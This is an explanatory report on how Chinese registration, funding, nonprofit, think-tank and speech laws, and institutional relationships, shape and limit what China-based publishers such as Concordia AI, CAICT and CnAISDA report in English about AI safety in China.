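# How Chinese law and politics limit what China-based organizations can report about AI safety in China

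## The organizations that report on Chinese AI safety from inside China

Much of what English-language readers know about AI safety work in China comes from organizations that operate there, above all the Beijing-based Concordia AI. Concordia AI writes in English about what Chinese officials, scientists and companies do to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Like any organization in mainland China, it must follow Chinese rules on speech, secrecy, data and civil society. It also depends on the goodwill of some of the institutions it writes about.

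A report from Beijing can be accurate and still omit things that its publisher could not obtain or could not safely print, and a reader abroad cannot tell from the text what is missing. How far to rely on the report depends on who published it, under what rules, and with whose cooperation. This applies to every China-based publisher, meaning any private, academic or state-run organization that operates in mainland China and issues reports on Chinese AI safety.

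### What the reports contain, and why readers abroad use them

Concordia AI's annual report covers policy, technical research, China's positions in international talks, expert and public opinion, and industry practice, as the group's Kwan Yee Ng explained in *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on the report. It contains summaries of documents, counts of papers, statements by experts and, more recently, tests of AI models. Outsiders can check some of this much more easily than the rest.

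Policy summaries are the easiest of these organizations' publications to check. An issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, summarizes the eight standards proposed in a report on the security of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The same paragraph forecasts which standard is most likely to come out soon. Anyone who reads Chinese can check the summary against the original report, but the forecast is the editors' judgment.

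Counts of papers and research groups are less certain than they look, because someone has to decide which ones to include. For the spring 2024 edition of its annual report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety, which is work on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. The count for April 2026 was 57, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). A rise that large is probably real, but the group counts are harder to interpret. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview from October 2025, Concordia AI's founder Brian Tse said around 31 groups had published a few papers on AI safety. The July 2026 edition of the report has 28 "key" groups.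 Perhaps some groups stopped publishing while total output grew by more than half, or perhaps the criteria for including them changed. The figures also measure publications, not funding or full-time jobs, as EconoTimes points out.

Most expert statements come from conferences. Concordia AI reported that at a 2023 forum on AI governance, Zhou Bowen, then a professor at Tsinghua University, called for governing AI models over their whole life cycle and managing risks that include existential ones. Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at the American AI company Anthropic, also spoke at the forum. Few foreign analysts attend such meetings, and even fewer can follow both the Chinese and the foreign speakers.

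Readers abroad rely on these publishers partly because of limited access and language barriers. The podcast host who interviewed Tse, for example, said that he had never been to China. He had hoped to attend a conference there that summer but could not go, and told Tse he would have to get it "second hand" from him. He still came away thinking that the burden of proof should lie on people who use claims about China to justify their own haste.

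A third reason is the shortage of alternatives. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, summarizes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and only nine of those results appeared at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, although the companies may have tested in private. Anyone who wants to know how a Chinese model behaves therefore often has to turn to a third party. Some outside observers do write about the field. For *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), three contributors traveled to Shanghai in July for the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main annual AI gathering, but a single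 visit can't replace reading the documents every month.

The reports also inform decisions that matter. A Concordia AI delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October 2026 and met technology companies in New York and Washington, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. Ng said that American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. A group in Beijing is unusually well placed to hear about the Chinese leadership's intentions, but it also takes an unusual risk when it answers questions about them.

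### Concordia AI

Tse worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI safety, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's contributor biography, *Brian Tse* (2025). He told The Cognitive Revolution that his interest in AI began at Tsinghua University and a deep-learning hardware start-up. He then became an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, and around 2019 he advised OpenAI on the release of its early language models. Back in Beijing, he helped the Beijing Academy of AI write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. Around that time, he founded Concordia AI to connect the Chinese and Western discussions.

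In its newest description of itself, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the organization calls itself "a mission-driven, independent social enterprise". A social enterprise has a public purpose and earns or raises money much as a business does. The organization is a "startup" in the Bush China Foundation's biography *Brian Tse*, while the host of Carnegie Council's 2024 podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* simply called it independent. None of these labels shows how the group is registered or who supervises it.

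Tse divides the work into three parts. Staff sit on national committees that set AI standards and advise government bodies. They help AI companies and laboratories write and implement safety frameworks. They also promote international dialogue, including by running forums, attending United Nations meetings and AI summits, and explaining Chinese developments to foreigners. Ng's international work has included "Track II" dialogues, in which people without official authority talk across borders, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. She is also listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which more than 100 experts survey the science.

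Concordia AI publishes its English reports as part of its dialogue work, but it also takes part in the standards system and advises the industry that it writes about. This involvement is a large part of why its staff know so much, but it also gives them a stake in how the subject looks. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an opinion piece for Time magazine, Tse argues against the premise that China does not care about AI safety. The reports may well support his case, but the people who compiled the evidence also hold a position on what it means.

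Its main English outputs are these:

- *State of AI Safety in China*, the broad survey, with editions in 2023, 2024, 2025 and on 14 July 2026. The latest came with an interactive website.
- Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter, which had reached its 31st regular brief by 29 October 2026 and also carries analysis and event reports.
- The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models from 15 developers, American and Chinese, for risks in cyber offense, biology, chemistry and loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system). In the launch post, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI presented it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. A second version followed on 19 July 2026.
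- The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of procedures for developers, which Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory. The first version dates from July 2025 and a version 2.0 has since replaced it. In November 2026 Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI added a companion for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### The other publishers

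Concordia AI is the most visible of these publishers in English, but much of what it reports comes from other organizations. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, publishes research on AI governance and tests models. ChinAI, a newsletter of translations, covered CAICT's invitation to companies to register for its 2026 assessments. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions, launched in February 2025. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It introduced itself internationally at the Paris AI summit (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025) and that summer hosted the first WAIC plenary on AI safety (Concordia AI, *Special Edition* on the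 conference).

Laboratories routinely publish in English, the language of the field. For example, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes a system of tests for frontier risks. University centers focus more on policy. At a center at Fudan University in Shanghai, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) reviews developments since China's global action plan on AI governance, and *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) introduces the international report to the center's readers.

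| Kind of publisher | Examples | Typical output | Usual route to English readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social enterprise | Concordia AI | Surveys, newsletter, model tests | Writes in English |
| State think tank | CAICT | Research reports, assessments of company models | Outside translators and summaries |
| Network of institutions | CnAISDA | Conference sessions, contact with foreign institutes | Its own events, and accounts by others |
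| State-backed laboratory | Shanghai AI Lab; Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Technical reports, benchmarks | Papers in English |
| University center | Institutes at Tsinghua and Fudan | Policy reports, commentary, forums | Some reports in English |

These publishers' work overlaps considerably. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) credits Concordia AI with conducting the biological and chemical evaluations, and the 2026 update acknowledges Concordia AI again. The lab also co-authored roughly one in ten of the frontier safety papers in Concordia AI's 2026 count. So when two China-based publishers agree, readers cannot assume that separate teams did the work.

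### The party-state and the word anquan

The party-state is the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs. The two are hard to separate. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and AI services, is both a government agency and the office of a Party commission, so a technical regulator in this system also has political duties. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's aims for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain individual companies and scientists.

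The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and security in official use includes the political security of the regime. In September 2026, the minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks from AI, one of which was the threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

According to China Media Project, official *anquan* ("safety") tests for Chinese chatbots include questions on core socialist values, human rights and Taiwan. "Safety test" is a correct translation, but it hides this political part. A foreign reader who sees in an English report that a chatbot passed the test will probably picture a model that refuses to help build a weapon, and so can mistake obedience to censorship rules for protection against catastrophe.

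Translators can keep both meanings of *anquan*, as Ding does in *ChinAI #343* by rendering it as "Safety/Security" in the title of a CAICT report. The English names of institutions rarely preserve both. CnAISDA's Chinese name is literally the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", where "safety" translates the same ambiguous *anquan*. Its English name puts safety before development.

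*Anquan* can mean safety in the sense a Western researcher would recognize, as well as censorship. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarized a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence, though it ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to occur soon. The same people often deal with both senses. A standards group described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* is chaired by the director of Shanghai AI Lab, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, cybersecurity bodies, and an institute of the police ministry. Readers can usually tell which hazard a document is about from the hazards it lists, but not from the word *anquan* alone.

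### Rules that forbid, rules that are vague, and relationships that discourage

A gap in a Chinese report can have at least three different causes, which call for different kinds of suspicion, but outsiders tend to attribute every gap to censorship.

Some rules are specific enough that a reader can look them up and work out fairly well what they forbid and to whom they apply. For example, according to EconoTimes's summary, China's Overseas NGO Law bars foreign nonprofits from running or financing activities in China unless they register an office there or file temporary activities through a Chinese partner.

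Other rules impose a duty without stating what would breach it. Since a 2023 amendment, Article 4 of the Charity Law has stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, though whether this law binds a given publisher depends on how the publisher is registered. The wording leaves unclear whether a charity would breach this duty by publishing evidence that a ministry failed to enforce its own AI rules. The charity has to guess how an official would read the article, and a cautious guess may leave out more than the law requires. Two publishers can interpret the same vague rule differently, which makes its effects much harder to predict than those of a ban.

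An organization's relationships can discourage it from publishing criticism even when no rule forbids it. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, Tse advises the World AI Conference, sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, and serves as an expert for the national think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. Concordia AI also holds a forum at the conference. Even without a threat, staff can see that a harsh passage about one of these bodies might damage the relationship. Cutting the passage for that reason would be self-censorship, which means leaving out or softening something to avoid punishment or loss of access, without an order to do so.

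An episode from outside AI shows that partners can withdraw quickly, even when no law requires it. In October 2026 a video resurfaced in which the French footballer Kylian Mbappé mentioned a meme of his face on a "Chinese dictator", apparently Mao Zedong. At least three Chinese brands ended their deals with him and the state broadcaster suspended Spanish league matches, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). A joke about Mao is very different from a table of model evaluations, so the case doesn't indicate how likely such a reaction would be in AI policy.

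Consultants and journalists in every country worry about losing access. But a China-based publisher's regulator, collaborators and event hosts may all belong to, or depend on, the same party-state, so a quarrel with one can damage its relations with the others. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that the technology and policy worlds in Chinese cities are "quite intertwined".

The public record contains little evidence about whether any of this changed a particular Concordia AI report. Tse's positions show what the organization could lose, but not that anyone softened any wording to keep them. A ban has a text, and a vague rule has at least some enforcement cases. Pressure from a relationship usually has neither, so the best chance of detecting it is to compare the report with what people outside the relationship have written about the same events.

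## Finding out whom the publisher answers to: registration, supervision and money

An organization in mainland China must register before it can sign a lease, hire staff or open a bank account in its own name. The type of registration determines which officials approve the organization and who may inspect or close it. Readers can usually look up the type, and it is a better guide to whom a publisher answers to than words such as "independent" or "institute".

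### The legal forms open to a policy group

Nonprofit groups register with the civil affairs authorities as social organizations. Those with members, such as scholarly associations, register as social groups. Research bodies without members register as private non-enterprise units, which newer laws call social service institutions. In 1998, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations that put both forms under "dual management". Founders must first find a supervising unit, which is a government department or a body authorized by the government, and the civil affairs bureau will register the group only with that unit's consent.

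Organizations struggle to find a supervising unit, because an official who agrees to supervise a small policy group gains little and may share the blame if the group causes trouble. Since 2013 the central government has let some kinds of organization, including scientific and technical ones, register without a supervising unit, but it kept the requirement for private think tanks.

A public institution is a body that the state, or another organization using state assets, sets up to provide services such as research or education. CAICT is one. Founders with private money can't choose this form, but they can start a company, which needs no sponsor.

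| Legal form | Who approves it | Who inspects it | How it can close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social group or social service institution | Civil affairs bureau, usually after a supervising unit consents | Both bodies, through a yearly report on activities, staff and finances | Civil affairs revokes the registration |
| Public institution | The state body that founds it, and the office that controls public-sector posts | The founding body | The founding body merges or dissolves it |
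| Company | Local market regulator | Market regulator and tax office | Market regulator revokes the business license, for example over serious harm to national security |

The rule on Party cells is much the same for every legal form of organization. The Party's constitution requires a Party organization wherever three or more full members work, including in companies and social organizations. The Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Party activities, and since 2018 the civil affairs ministry has required social organizations to write Party-building into their charters.

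The influence of a Party cell varies far more between organizations than the rule does. In a small consultancy, the cell may do little beyond holding study sessions. At a university, the Party has a hand in choosing the leadership, and research priorities stay in line with national goals. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that university presidents are generally Party officials. A reader therefore learns little from the existence of a cell alone, and more from finding out who appoints the director.

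### Why a policy group might be a company

For a small group without a sponsor, registering as a company is often the only practical choice. A company can sign contracts and issue invoices from the start, but it can't register as a charity or raise donations from the public, and officials can penalize it for operating like a nonprofit. The Open Constitution Initiative, a legal aid and research group in Beijing, had registered as a company and taken money from Yale Law School. In 2009 the tax authorities fined it 1.42 million yuan, and the civil affairs bureau banned its research center as an unregistered organization.

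Concordia AI calls itself a "social enterprise", which is not one of the legal forms and is not defined in any national law. Some local governments, such as Chengdu's, certify social enterprises under their own criteria, but elsewhere any company may use the term. The label may sincerely describe the group's purpose, but it does not show who owns the organization, and the owners may still take out profits unless the company's own articles forbid it.

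A company needs revenue or investors, and the Chinese market for AI safety rewards some kinds of work much more than others. Nick Corvino's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, published by ChinaTalk in March 2026, traces the demand to a filing requirement. Companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must file with the CAC, which checks, among other things, that the model won't give politically forbidden answers. When Corvino posed as a student start-up, online vendors quoted him 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) to handle the filing.

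More serious firms also sell adversarial testing, and one of them, RealAI, researches loss of control. But regulators have focused on political and social content. According to ChinaTalk, officials hardly reacted when leading Chinese models did badly on tests of severe risks such as biological misuse. Developers have therefore had little commercial reason to buy deeper tests.

Donations do not obviously fill the funding gap. In a later essay, which EconoTimes summarized, Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". Chinese donors gave social organizations and Red Cross bodies about 151 billion yuan in 2023, over three quarters of it from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, but nobody has worked out how much, if any, went to AI safety.

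### Foreign money and the police

Foundations fund much of the deeper AI safety research in the West, so a Chinese group short of money might turn to them. China's law on foreign nonprofits, in force since 1 January 2017, makes this difficult. It puts the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, in charge of supervising these nonprofits. In *Transcript*, an episode of the Sinica podcast, Kuo (2025) interviews the law professor Mark Sidel, who has written widely on how the security state became central to managing foreign civil society groups.

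The law covers foundations, associations, think tanks and other nonprofits from outside the mainland, including Hong Kong. They can either open a representative office, which needs a Chinese supervising unit and police registration, or run a temporary activity with a Chinese partner. A temporary activity can last up to a year, and the partner files the paperwork at least 15 days ahead. The money for it must go through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately, as EconoTimes notes.

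Article 16 allows only state organs, official mass organizations, public institutions and social organizations to act as partners. A policy group that registered as a company to avoid needing a sponsor therefore can't be the Chinese partner for a foreign foundation's temporary project. It would have to bring in a university or another eligible body, which would then hold the money.

Article 32 prohibits organizations and individuals on the mainland from accepting a commission or funding from a foreign nonprofit to carry out activities on its behalf if the nonprofit has neither registered nor filed. Police investigating a suspected breach may enter offices, question people and copy or seal files. In serious cases they can detain those responsible for up to ten days.

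The phrase "on its behalf" is hard to interpret. Suppose a foundation in California pays a Beijing company to write a report on Chinese AI policy. The company could argue that the foundation is simply a customer buying research. The police could answer that the contract is a disguised grant, since the law also covers indirect funding and acting as an agent in disguise. The law doesn't clearly separate a purchase from a disguised grant, so a cautious group has reason to refuse money that it might have been allowed to take.

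The law does not cover all foreign ties. It exempts a foreign company's consulting fees, because the company is not a nonprofit. Article 53 leaves exchanges between Chinese and foreign universities, and between research institutes in science and engineering, to other rules. University laboratories can therefore cooperate with foreign groups more easily than small private groups can. Corvino argues that the rules on nonprofit activity favor work inside established institutions, and 20 of the 28 key research groups in Concordia AI's 2026 count are at universities. But universities dominate basic research in many countries, so the law is probably only part of the reason.

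### The rules for think tanks and charities

In January 2015, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued an opinion on building "new-type think tanks with Chinese characteristics". It defines them as nonprofit research bodies meant to serve Party and government decision-making, and sets the principle that the Party manages think tanks.

In May 2017, the Ministry of Civil Affairs, the Party's propaganda department and several other agencies issued an opinion applying this to non-state think tanks. Under the opinion, these think tanks should be nonprofits, register with the civil affairs authorities and have a supervising unit. Both documents are policy opinions rather than statutes, but they guide the officials who decide on registrations.

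A company that does policy research falls outside the 2017 definition. It does not need a sponsor, but it would have a weak case for calling itself a think tank if an official objected.

Under the Charity Law, whose amended version took effect on 5 September 2024, only nonprofit organizations, such as foundations, social groups and social service institutions, can be charities. A publisher that is a company is therefore not a charity, and the law's article on Party leadership of charitable work does not govern its ordinary business. But the general laws on speech and secrecy apply to companies too.

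### How the Unirule Institute closed

Officials used these rules against the Unirule Institute of Economics, a private think tank that Mao Yushi and several other pro-market economists founded in Beijing in 1993. It operated partly through a consulting company.

Unirule's closure took more than two years. In January 2017 internet regulators in Beijing shut down its website and social media accounts. In July 2018 agents for its landlord welded the office door shut with staff inside, in a dispute that Unirule blamed on official pressure. Later that year the market regulator revoked the consulting company's license. In August 2019 Unirule announced that it would close, because local officials had declared it unregistered and unauthorized.

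Each step had an administrative or commercial pretext, and none required a court to find that anything Unirule had published was false or illegal. Unirule lost its readers first, then its premises, and then the company that let it do business, which left little to ban.

The Unirule case is a poor guide to how likely a group that writes about AI safety is to be closed. Unirule argued for privatization and limits on state power, and in July 2018 it published an essay by the law professor Xu Zhangrun attacking the abolition of presidential term limits. AI safety, by contrast, has the leadership's approval. Concordia AI reported that Xi Jinping treated it as part of national security at a Politburo study session in February 2025. But an AI safety group registered as a company would be in the same weak legal position as Unirule, because a company license protects a policy group only until some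 agency decides that the company is really an unregistered institute.

### What this means for Concordia AI

Concordia AI has used more than one name. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the first edition of the group's survey to "Concordia Consulting". That name suggests a company but doesn't prove that the group is registered as one, because a trading name can differ from the registered name. An entry in a Chinese register would settle whether it is a company, and a reader should search under the group's Chinese name, Anyuan AI (安远AI), as well as the English one.

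Concordia AI's funding is harder to trace. Neither ChinaTalk's survey of the safety market nor EconoTimes's article on funding covers its income. This gap in press coverage is not evidence that the group hides its funders. It does have enough money to grow. In spring 2026 it announced that seven people would join over the following months, for work including research, events and safety testing.

Concordia AI describes its monitoring platform as an effort to "independently evaluate safety", and it also advises AI companies. These two roles need not conflict, but readers need its client list to check whether any of the 15 developers whose models it tests also pays it for advice.

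It also matters whether the publisher has a sister organization outside the mainland. The law on foreign nonprofits would apply to a nonprofit in Hong Kong, Singapore or the United States that paid for work in Beijing, but not to a foreign company with the same owners. Chinese registers alone are not enough to establish whether a sister organization exists, since they list an overseas body only if it owns shares in the Chinese one or has registered with the police.

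Concordia AI's institutional ties are much easier to see than its finances. Alongside the 2026 Munich Security Conference, it co-hosted a workshop on AI crises with two Tsinghua centers, the Carnegie Endowment and two groups at Oxford. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia AI, whose delegation to the United States in autumn 2026 also attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley and events around the United Nations General Assembly, according to Maxwell.

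These foreign ties give the group some protection, since people abroad would notice if it were closed. They also put it at risk, because the police take a particular interest in money and instructions from foreign nonprofits. Which effect is stronger probably depends on relations between China and the United States.

### Who writes the standards that it reports on

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) describes TC260 as a committee within China's official national standards body. TC260 drafts the national standards on AI security, and on 20 March 2026 it announced WG9, a working group for AI safety. Until then, a group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies had done most of this work.

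Concordia AI's newsletter named the leaders of WG9. The chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. The four vice-chairs are:

- Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team
- Wei Kai of CAICT
- Sheng Xiaobao of the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security
- Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a government cybersecurity body

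One of these bodies belongs to the police ministry, which also supervises foreign nonprofits. The group's membership also helps explain its agenda. At its first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks, but only some of the priorities that TC260 published a few days later concern frontier AI safety. They include security grading for AI applications, rules for humanlike chatbots, personal data protection, agent safety and guardrails.

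Zhou's laboratory co-wrote the risk management framework with Concordia AI. Concordia AI also reports that the AI Industry Alliance, which Tse advises on safety, works closely with CAICT. When Concordia AI assesses WG9 or CAICT in its newsletter, it is therefore writing about colleagues.

A committee seat makes a group dependent on the people who can withdraw it, and they are often the subjects of its reports. Members learn early what a draft contains and why a clause changed, so a group that lost its seat would lose information as well as standing.

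Despite this dependence, Concordia AI has included unwelcome facts in its newsletter. In the issue that announced WG9, it also covered a new version of the AI safety benchmark from CAICT, an institute it has good reason to keep on good terms with. It praised the benchmark's wider scope, but pointed out that CAICT's published results had narrowed during 2025 to hallucinations and coding models, and that it was not yet clear when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks. The tone is mild, but a critic of CAICT could use these points.

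### Publishers closer to the state

CAICT's position is clearer than Concordia AI's because CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, which appoints its leaders and uses its research. This gives it powers that a private publisher lacks. After 17 Chinese companies endorsed the alliance's AI safety commitments in December 2024, CAICT asked them to report on their safety teams and test data by the following March, according to Concordia AI. A private group could ask the same questions, but companies would have much less reason to answer.

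CAICT therefore probably knows more about company practice than any other publisher in this field, but it does not publish everything it knows. Its benchmark results have usually appeared without the companies' names, so readers can learn that many systems fail a test but not which ones. Because CAICT's researchers work for the ministry that oversees the industry they describe, it is safest to read a CAICT report as close to an official statement, though it is not automatically ministry policy.

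CnAISDA is harder to classify. Concordia AI listed eight founding members: Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID, which like CAICT is under the industry ministry, had little previous connection with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to handle coordination, or to argue for development against the safety specialists.

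Before the launch event, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* could not establish who, if anyone, led the network. Its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that the network had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 staff. It also found that the network had no website in Chinese. The network does have one in English, which suggests that it is mainly for foreigners and fits the conclusion of Singer and colleagues that its chief function is to represent China abroad.

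CnAISDA has ties to the government, but their nature is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote that the network had government support. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claims of backing credible but could not tell which ministry had given it. Concordia AI noted that state media covered the launch widely, although no government representative had publicly endorsed the network.

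This vagueness lets the network discuss catastrophic risk with foreign institutes and lets the government disown whatever it dislikes. CnAISDA's launch document, for example, put the United Nations at the center of AI governance, as Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had done at Davos three weeks earlier. It also called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten human existence. The UN's central role was already Chinese policy, but the appearance of the thresholds in the same document does not show that they were policy too.

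Other publishers are even closer to the security services. Concordia AI summarized an essay on AI and national security by the head of a research center's office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the national security authorities. The Party's propaganda department approved the center's creation. Such an essay is good evidence of how security officials think about AI, but weak evidence that their policies work.

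### What to look up, and where

The quickest check is to look at the publisher's unified social credit code, an 18-character identifier that every registered organization in mainland China has. The first two digits show the legal form: 91 for a company, 51 for a social group, 52 for a social service institution, 53 for a foundation and 12 for a public institution. Most registers of these organizations are in Chinese, and some block visitors from abroad.

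| What to look up | Where | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, legal representative and penalties of a company | National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System | Who controls it, and whether regulators have acted against it |
| Supervising unit of a nonprofit | The civil affairs ministry's register of social organizations | Which body sponsors it and reviews its yearly report |
| Founding body of a public institution | The register of public institutions | Which part of the state appoints its leaders |
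| Operator of a website | The filing number at the foot of the page, in the industry ministry's database | The legal name behind an English brand |
| Foreign nonprofit partners | The police ministry's lists of representative offices and temporary activities | Whether foreign funding went through the legal channel |
| Foreign grants and sister organizations | Foundations' grant databases and tax filings; company registers in Hong Kong, Singapore, Britain and the United States | Money and owners that Chinese registers miss |
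| Seats on standards committees | Forewords of published standards, which list the drafters; staff biographies | Whether the publisher helped write the rules it assesses |
| Clients, co-authors and event hosts | Acknowledgments, conference programs and the publisher's own news | Whose goodwill it needs |

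## What may be said: rules on speech and publishing

China's rules on speech range from criminal laws that carry years in prison to licensing rules with fines a small company could pay. Nearly all depend on terms so broad that a writer can't be sure in advance which sentences would break the rules.

### Crimes

Inciting subversion is the gravest of the speech crimes. Article 105 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2020) punishes anyone who incites others to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system "by spreading rumors, slandering, or any other means". "Any other means" could cover almost any kind of writing. The sentence is up to five years, or at least five for ringleaders and grave cases, with a maximum of 15 according to Human Rights Watch (2015). Article 106 sets a heavier penalty for anyone who commits the crime in collusion with an overseas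 organization or person, and Article 107 punishes anyone who funds it. Neither article makes a foreign partnership a crime in itself.

Courts have convicted people of this crime without showing that their writing did any harm. In 2008 a court in Zhejiang province upheld a four-year sentence for Lu Gengsong, a freelance writer who had published essays on foreign websites. *Zhejiang Court Affirms Lu Gengsong Sentence* (2008), by the US government's Congressional-Executive Commission on China, notes that the judges did not explain how the essays amounted to slander or what damage they had caused. But Lu had called the Communist Party's government illegitimate and urged its opponents to unite against it. AI safety reports contain nothing like that, so their publishers are unlikely to face this charge.

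"Picking quarrels and provoking trouble" is a much easier charge to bring. Luo explains in *Picking Quarrels* that Article 293 of the Criminal Law lists four kinds of disorderly behavior. Three involve attacking or harassing people or seizing or damaging property. The fourth is "making a commotion" that causes serious disorder in a public place, and in 2013 the highest court and the highest prosecution office extended it to online speech. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison, or ten for people who repeatedly gather others to commit the offense.

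Prosecutors brought 113,850 such cases in 2019, but that figure includes brawls and vandalism as well as speech. Luo reviewed hundreds of verdicts and found that the authorities had used the charge against criticism of real estate policy, complaints about quarantine facilities and a work of fiction. Outsiders can no longer easily repeat this review, because the number of these verdicts in the courts' public database fell from more than 100,000 to none in 2021. A research team at the Supreme People's Court concluded in 2023 that the charge was overused.

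Insulting or slandering "heroes and martyrs" is punishable by up to three years in prison, according to Sixth Tone. The crime covers damage to their "reputation and honor", which could include unwelcome historical research. A report on AI has little reason to discuss them, but it might break the law if it printed a chatbot's rude answer about a martyr as a test example.

### Police penalties

Under a law on public security penalties, the police can punish lesser offenses without going to court. NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, explains in its *NPC Calendar* (2025) that the police both investigate these cases and decide the penalty. They can detain a person for up to 15 days, or 20 for several offenses together. A revised version of the law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added around 30 offenses to the original 152.

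Three offenses in the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Penalties for Violations of Public Security Administration* (2025) bear most directly on speech:

| Conduct | Penalty | Vague term |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately spreading rumors, or otherwise intentionally disturbing public order (Article 29) | 5 to 10 days' detention and possibly a fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about $140); less in minor cases | "rumors" |
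| Picking quarrels in ways that disturb social order (Article 30) | 5 to 10 days' detention or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan; up to 15 days in more serious cases | "other acts" |
| Insulting or slandering heroes and martyrs (Article 35) | 5 to 10 days' detention or a fine of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan; up to 15 days in more serious cases | "harming the public interest" |

When an organization commits an offense, the police punish the managers and staff who were responsible. The police can also deport foreigners or order them to leave the country. They can't punish an offense they don't discover within six months, but for a continuing offense the six months start when it ends. The law does not specify whether an article that stays online counts as a continuing offense.

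For a group whose director sits on official committees, the loss of standing from a few days' detention or a fine would probably do more harm than the penalty itself.

### Rules on online content and news

The Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on online content, which took effect in March 2020, apply to any organization or person who produces content. *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (Hao, 2019) gives an English text. Article 6 bans eleven categories of content, the broadest being content "harming the honor or interests of the State". The platform usually acts first. It must remove the content and report it to the authorities, and it can also suspend the account's updates or close the account. In serious cases, regulators can bar the producer from online services.

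The same rules list content the government wants more of, including material that presents "a real, three-dimensional and comprehensive China to the world". An English report on what Chinese scientists do about AI risk fits that description well. This may be one reason officials tolerate such reports, but I know of no official statement confirming this.

In December 2025 the authorities published a list of banned conduct for online influencers. According to China Daily, the list included distorting national policies and public events. Policy researchers may not count as influencers, but the wording shows why reporting on policy is difficult, since an accurate but unflattering account can look like a distortion to the officials who wrote the policy.

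News has its own licensing system. DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017) defines news as reporting and comment on politics, economics, military matters, foreign affairs "and other such social public affairs". Anyone who provides news to the public online needs a license. Only news organizations, bodies they control, and bodies under a news or propaganda department can get a license to produce original news, and private money may not fund newsgathering. The penalty for operating without a license is an order to stop and a fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan.

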